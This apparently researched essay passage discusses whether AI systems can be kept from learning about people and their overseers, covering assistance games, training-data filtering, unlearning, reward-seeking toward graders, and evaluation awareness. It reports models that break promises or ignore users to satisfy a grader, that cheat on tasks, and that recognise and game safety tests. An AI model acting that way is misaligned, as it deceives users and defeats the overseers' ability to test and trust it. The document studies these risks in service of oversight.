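Developers would also struggle to check whether the information had stayed hidden. Researchers can estimate how much a lender's records reveal about customers' types because those types vary between customers. Human nature is the same every time a developer trains a system, so researchers would have no such variation to measure. In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant said a suitable test might resemble a check for mutual information, but would need a concept that nobody had invented yet. Developers can more easily test whether a system has learned an individual overseer's habits, because they can compare how well it predicts her with how well it predicts other overseers.

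### Giving the system a better model instead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the opposite approach. In 2016 he and his colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel proposed treating the design of safe AI as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an AI share a goal, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The AI learns about it by interacting with her.

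For example, an assistant might be deciding whether to close a customer's old credit card. It estimates a 60% chance that closing the card would help her, which would score 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would harm her, which would score −20. Closing the card without asking would score −2 on average, and doing nothing would score 0. If the assistant asks first and she knows the right answer, it closes the card only when that helps her, and scores 6 on average.

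Those 6 points are the value of the information in her answer, calculated with the same formula as the value of a customer's file to the lender. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask permission and accept correction when it is unsure of the goal. It has no reason to trick her into agreeing, because closing a card she needs would lower its own score.

This works only if the assistant has a reasonable model of the human. If it assumed that she answered at random, it would learn nothing from her answer and would leave the card open even when she asked it to close it. If it assumed that she never made mistakes and she misread the question, it would close a card she needed. The designers have to provide assumptions about how people's words and actions reflect what they want. If those assumptions are wrong, the system may draw the wrong conclusions from everything it observes.

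The assistant also has to be scored by what is good for the customer, or it may have a reason to deceive her. In practice, developers usually have to measure something easier, such as whether she approves. An assistant that earned 10 points for every yes would score higher if it got her to agree to harmful changes too, and the human model that helped it understand her would also help it persuade her. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about approval therefore applies to assistance games whenever the system's score measures approval instead of what the customer really wants.

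The size of the task matters as well. In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah defended assistance games as a way to train systems for limited tasks. He rejected having an AI work out all of human values and then reshape the world to match them, and believed Russell did too.

### Systems that have already learned from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant warned that an AI trained on text and video made by people would be much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a virtual world. Today's leading models learned from human text, so developers can keep them from modelling people at all only if they can filter information about people out of the training data or remove what the models learned from it.

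The audit argument still applies to these models, but mainly as a reason to change how developers reward and check them. Information about what people like doesn't by itself make a system produce bad designs that look good. Something also has to encourage the system to use the information that way, as training on simulated users' ratings did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Even if developers can't remove this information from a model, they can avoid rewarding the model for approval alone.

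They can also add tests that don't depend on human judgement. Suppose the city runs each transit design through a traffic simulator, which 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones pass, no matter how convincing they look to the auditors. Among designs from the system that knows how to please people, 11% of those that pass the audit are good, compared with 36% of those that pass both the audit and the simulator. This works best if the engineers keep the simulator out of training, because a system rewarded for passing it might learn to exploit its flaws. In mathematics, a program that checks every step of a proof is a similar test, and understanding people doesn't help a system get a false proof past it.

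Garrabrant's boundary between physics and people remains practical for specialised systems, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. A general assistant would cross it constantly, but a narrower restriction might still work. An AI that writes software has to understand what its users want, but it rarely needs to consider when its reviewer gets tired or which parts of the code she skims. Overseers could treat such reasoning as a warning sign, though they would need reliable tools for seeing what the AI was reasoning about. The reasoning would also sometimes have an innocent purpose, such as making a change easier to review.

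Christiano's objection to secrecy is stronger for models trained on human text, because much of what he expected to leak out gradually is in their training data from the start. But the objection is weaker for facts that people can change. A company can't change human psychology once an AI has learned it, but it can rotate its reviewers, write new tests and choose at random which work to inspect. If those choices leak, the company can make new ones, just as it would change a stolen password.

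If a chatbot misled 50 customers and the lender's compliance officer read a random tenth of all chats, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that she read none of those conversations. The chatbot could still avoid detection if it could predict what kinds of misleading statement she would miss, and it could infer much of this from general information about how people read.

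## Can knowledge of people or of oversight be taken out of an AI system?

Developers can try to keep knowledge of a subject out of a language model by filtering documents about it from the training text. They can also train the finished model to stop using what it learned about the subject, which researchers call unlearning. The best evidence that filtering works comes from research on biological weapons.

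### Models that never read about dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by today's standards. The researchers listed technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training set.

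The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, but did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

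They also tried an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text but not of other text. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but quickly stopped working when the model was trained further, even on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand. Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge in place and only make it harder to reach.

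This retraining took just 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could do more of it. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good text harder to get than computing power, since the biology dataset they used came from a project that cost over $200,000.

Filtered models could still use the facts when researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, but no defence worked against retraining combined with a helpful passage. Similarly, a lender could train its chatbot without the compliance officer's list of forbidden phrases, but the chatbot could still use the list if it found a copy in a shared folder.

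### Why knowledge of people is harder to filter

Few documents describe a particular laboratory technique, and those that do share unusual words. But almost everything people write, including novels, product reviews and arguments about football, contains evidence of how they think.

A filter that catches 99% of relevant documents would leave two of the 200 that describe a technique, perhaps too few for a model to learn it. But the same filter would leave 100,000 of the 10 million that show people hurrying to beat a deadline. A filter strict enough to remove those as well would also remove much of the text from which the model learns language.

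Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. That shame makes people easier to pressure is a fact rather than a tendency, but a model can learn it from evidence as widely scattered as examples of rudeness, so it will probably resist filtering more like rudeness than like virology.

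*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this does less damage to the abilities developers want to keep, and it worked better on larger models. Such a filter could remove the sales tricks from a car dealer's memoir, but the remaining text would still contain information about people.

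Data about individuals are easier to find than knowledge about people in general. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of one language model removed sensitive identifying details from all their pretraining text. This protects the people whose details they removed, but it leaves the general knowledge in the text.

The developers of a specialised system could choose which training data to include instead of which to remove, as in Hubinger's proposal for an AI trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. They would also have to keep the system away from people's writing after this initial training. A lender that trained such a system on 300,000 customer chats of 1,000 tokens each would give it as much text about people as O'Brien and colleagues' models were given about biology in the longest retraining.

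### Filtering text about AI

Text about how developers test and monitor AI is a narrower target. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered a broader subject that includes it, removing most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. Their word lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of scenarios with two choices, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. One choice in each scenario was misaligned, meaning that it went against what an AI's developers intended.

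Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and others from textbooks. The researchers also trained models on extra, invented documents about AI systems facing situations like those in the articles.

| Training text | Misaligned choices (articles) | Misaligned choices (textbooks) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Invented examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
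| Invented examples of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples, which made up only about 1% of the training text, helped much more. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the models trained on them had more information about misbehaviour than the filtered model. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering is better at removing facts than at changing tendencies.

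The experiment measured what the models chose, not whether they could recognise a test or predict an overseer. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be useful for details such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is reading it. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering the same kind of text, along with descriptions of honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, but their own experiments concerned dangerous capabilities.

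A direct test would compare two models that differed only in whether they had been trained on such text, and measure how well each could distinguish a test from real work. This would take a lot of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of chip time, and their models were too small for long tasks.

### What a model learns from its grader

Even a perfect filter covers only what a model reads, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores reveal what the grader likes, just as Christiano expected training answers to reveal how people think. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, ratings were enough for a chatbot to learn which users would reward harmful advice.

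*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how a grader's supposed preferences affect versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

A model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

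| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions received the same information about the grader, but it affected the later version about five times as much. The earlier version resembled the AI negotiators that understood the other side's preferences but made little use of them. So information about an overseer can become more valuable during training even if the amount stays the same.

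On average over 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial style questions, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the effect changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at following any document. But the evidence comes from one run, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about promises made both versions more honest in general.

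Developers might try to exploit this sensitivity by planting false beliefs about the grader. The later version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed honesty would score well. But further training under a grader that rewarded something else would probably correct the belief. Planting false beliefs at scale is also difficult. When O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their training text, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

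A model can also learn about a grader from the task it is given. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for an odd number, but other data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user.

### Why attention to the grader spreads

A grader doesn't have to reward a habit directly for training to make it more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If selection is the only thing changing the population, the equation is:

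change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is the trait and *w* is success, which in this case means reward. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. In a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated with reward became more common even though the reward did not depend on them, and traits that correlated with low reward became less common.

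Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about what the grader wants. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success. The share of attempts that include such reasoning rises by about 1.8 percentage points in the first round, which is the covariance between including it and succeeding (0.009) divided by the average success rate (0.51). After 12 rounds, about half of all attempts include it.

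In real training, many other habits compete for the same reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. A trick for sorting lists earns reward only on sorting tasks, whereas working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on almost every task.

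This weakens the case for filtering, because a habit that starts out rare can still become dominant. If filtering cut the initial share in the example from 10% to one in a million, the habit would reach half of all attempts after 76 rounds instead of 12. *Physics of RL* describes a similar trade-off in a toy model, where more varied training can offset a lower initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning. Developers have good reasons to want varied training, since it also teaches a model to handle more kinds of work.

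Filtering would work better if the habit became so rare that it never appeared, because this kind of training can reinforce only what a model does. A one-in-a-million habit has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of 100,000 attempts, but would appear about ten times in a run of ten million.

### Models that suspect a test

A system that can recognise a test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards, even if it knows nothing about the people running it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

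Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. A model can recognise this without having read anything about AI testing, as long as it has learned what real situations look like. Filtering out text about evaluations might therefore do little to stop models from recognising tests.

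But a model that suspects a test in 96% of tests can't necessarily tell tests from ordinary conversations. Suppose 1% of its conversations are tests, and it also suspects a test in 5% of ordinary conversations. Its suspicions are then right only about 16% of the time. If it suspects a test in half of its ordinary conversations, they are right about 2% of the time. In that second case, a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well in at least half of its ordinary conversations.

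A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of what went on inside its models during automated audits. Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

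Another blogger, peralice (2026), tried to measure the effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The tentative experiment gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

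Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. Telling a model it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

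Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for. A model's knowledge of its overseers can therefore make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Developers can no longer realistically expect leading models never to suspect a test. They have a better chance of hiding which tasks are tests and what each test measures. The lender could build tests from last month's real chats, with the names and amounts changed, so that the opening message didn't reveal the test. Hiding it would get harder as the conversation went on, because whoever played the customer would have to keep answering like a real borrower.
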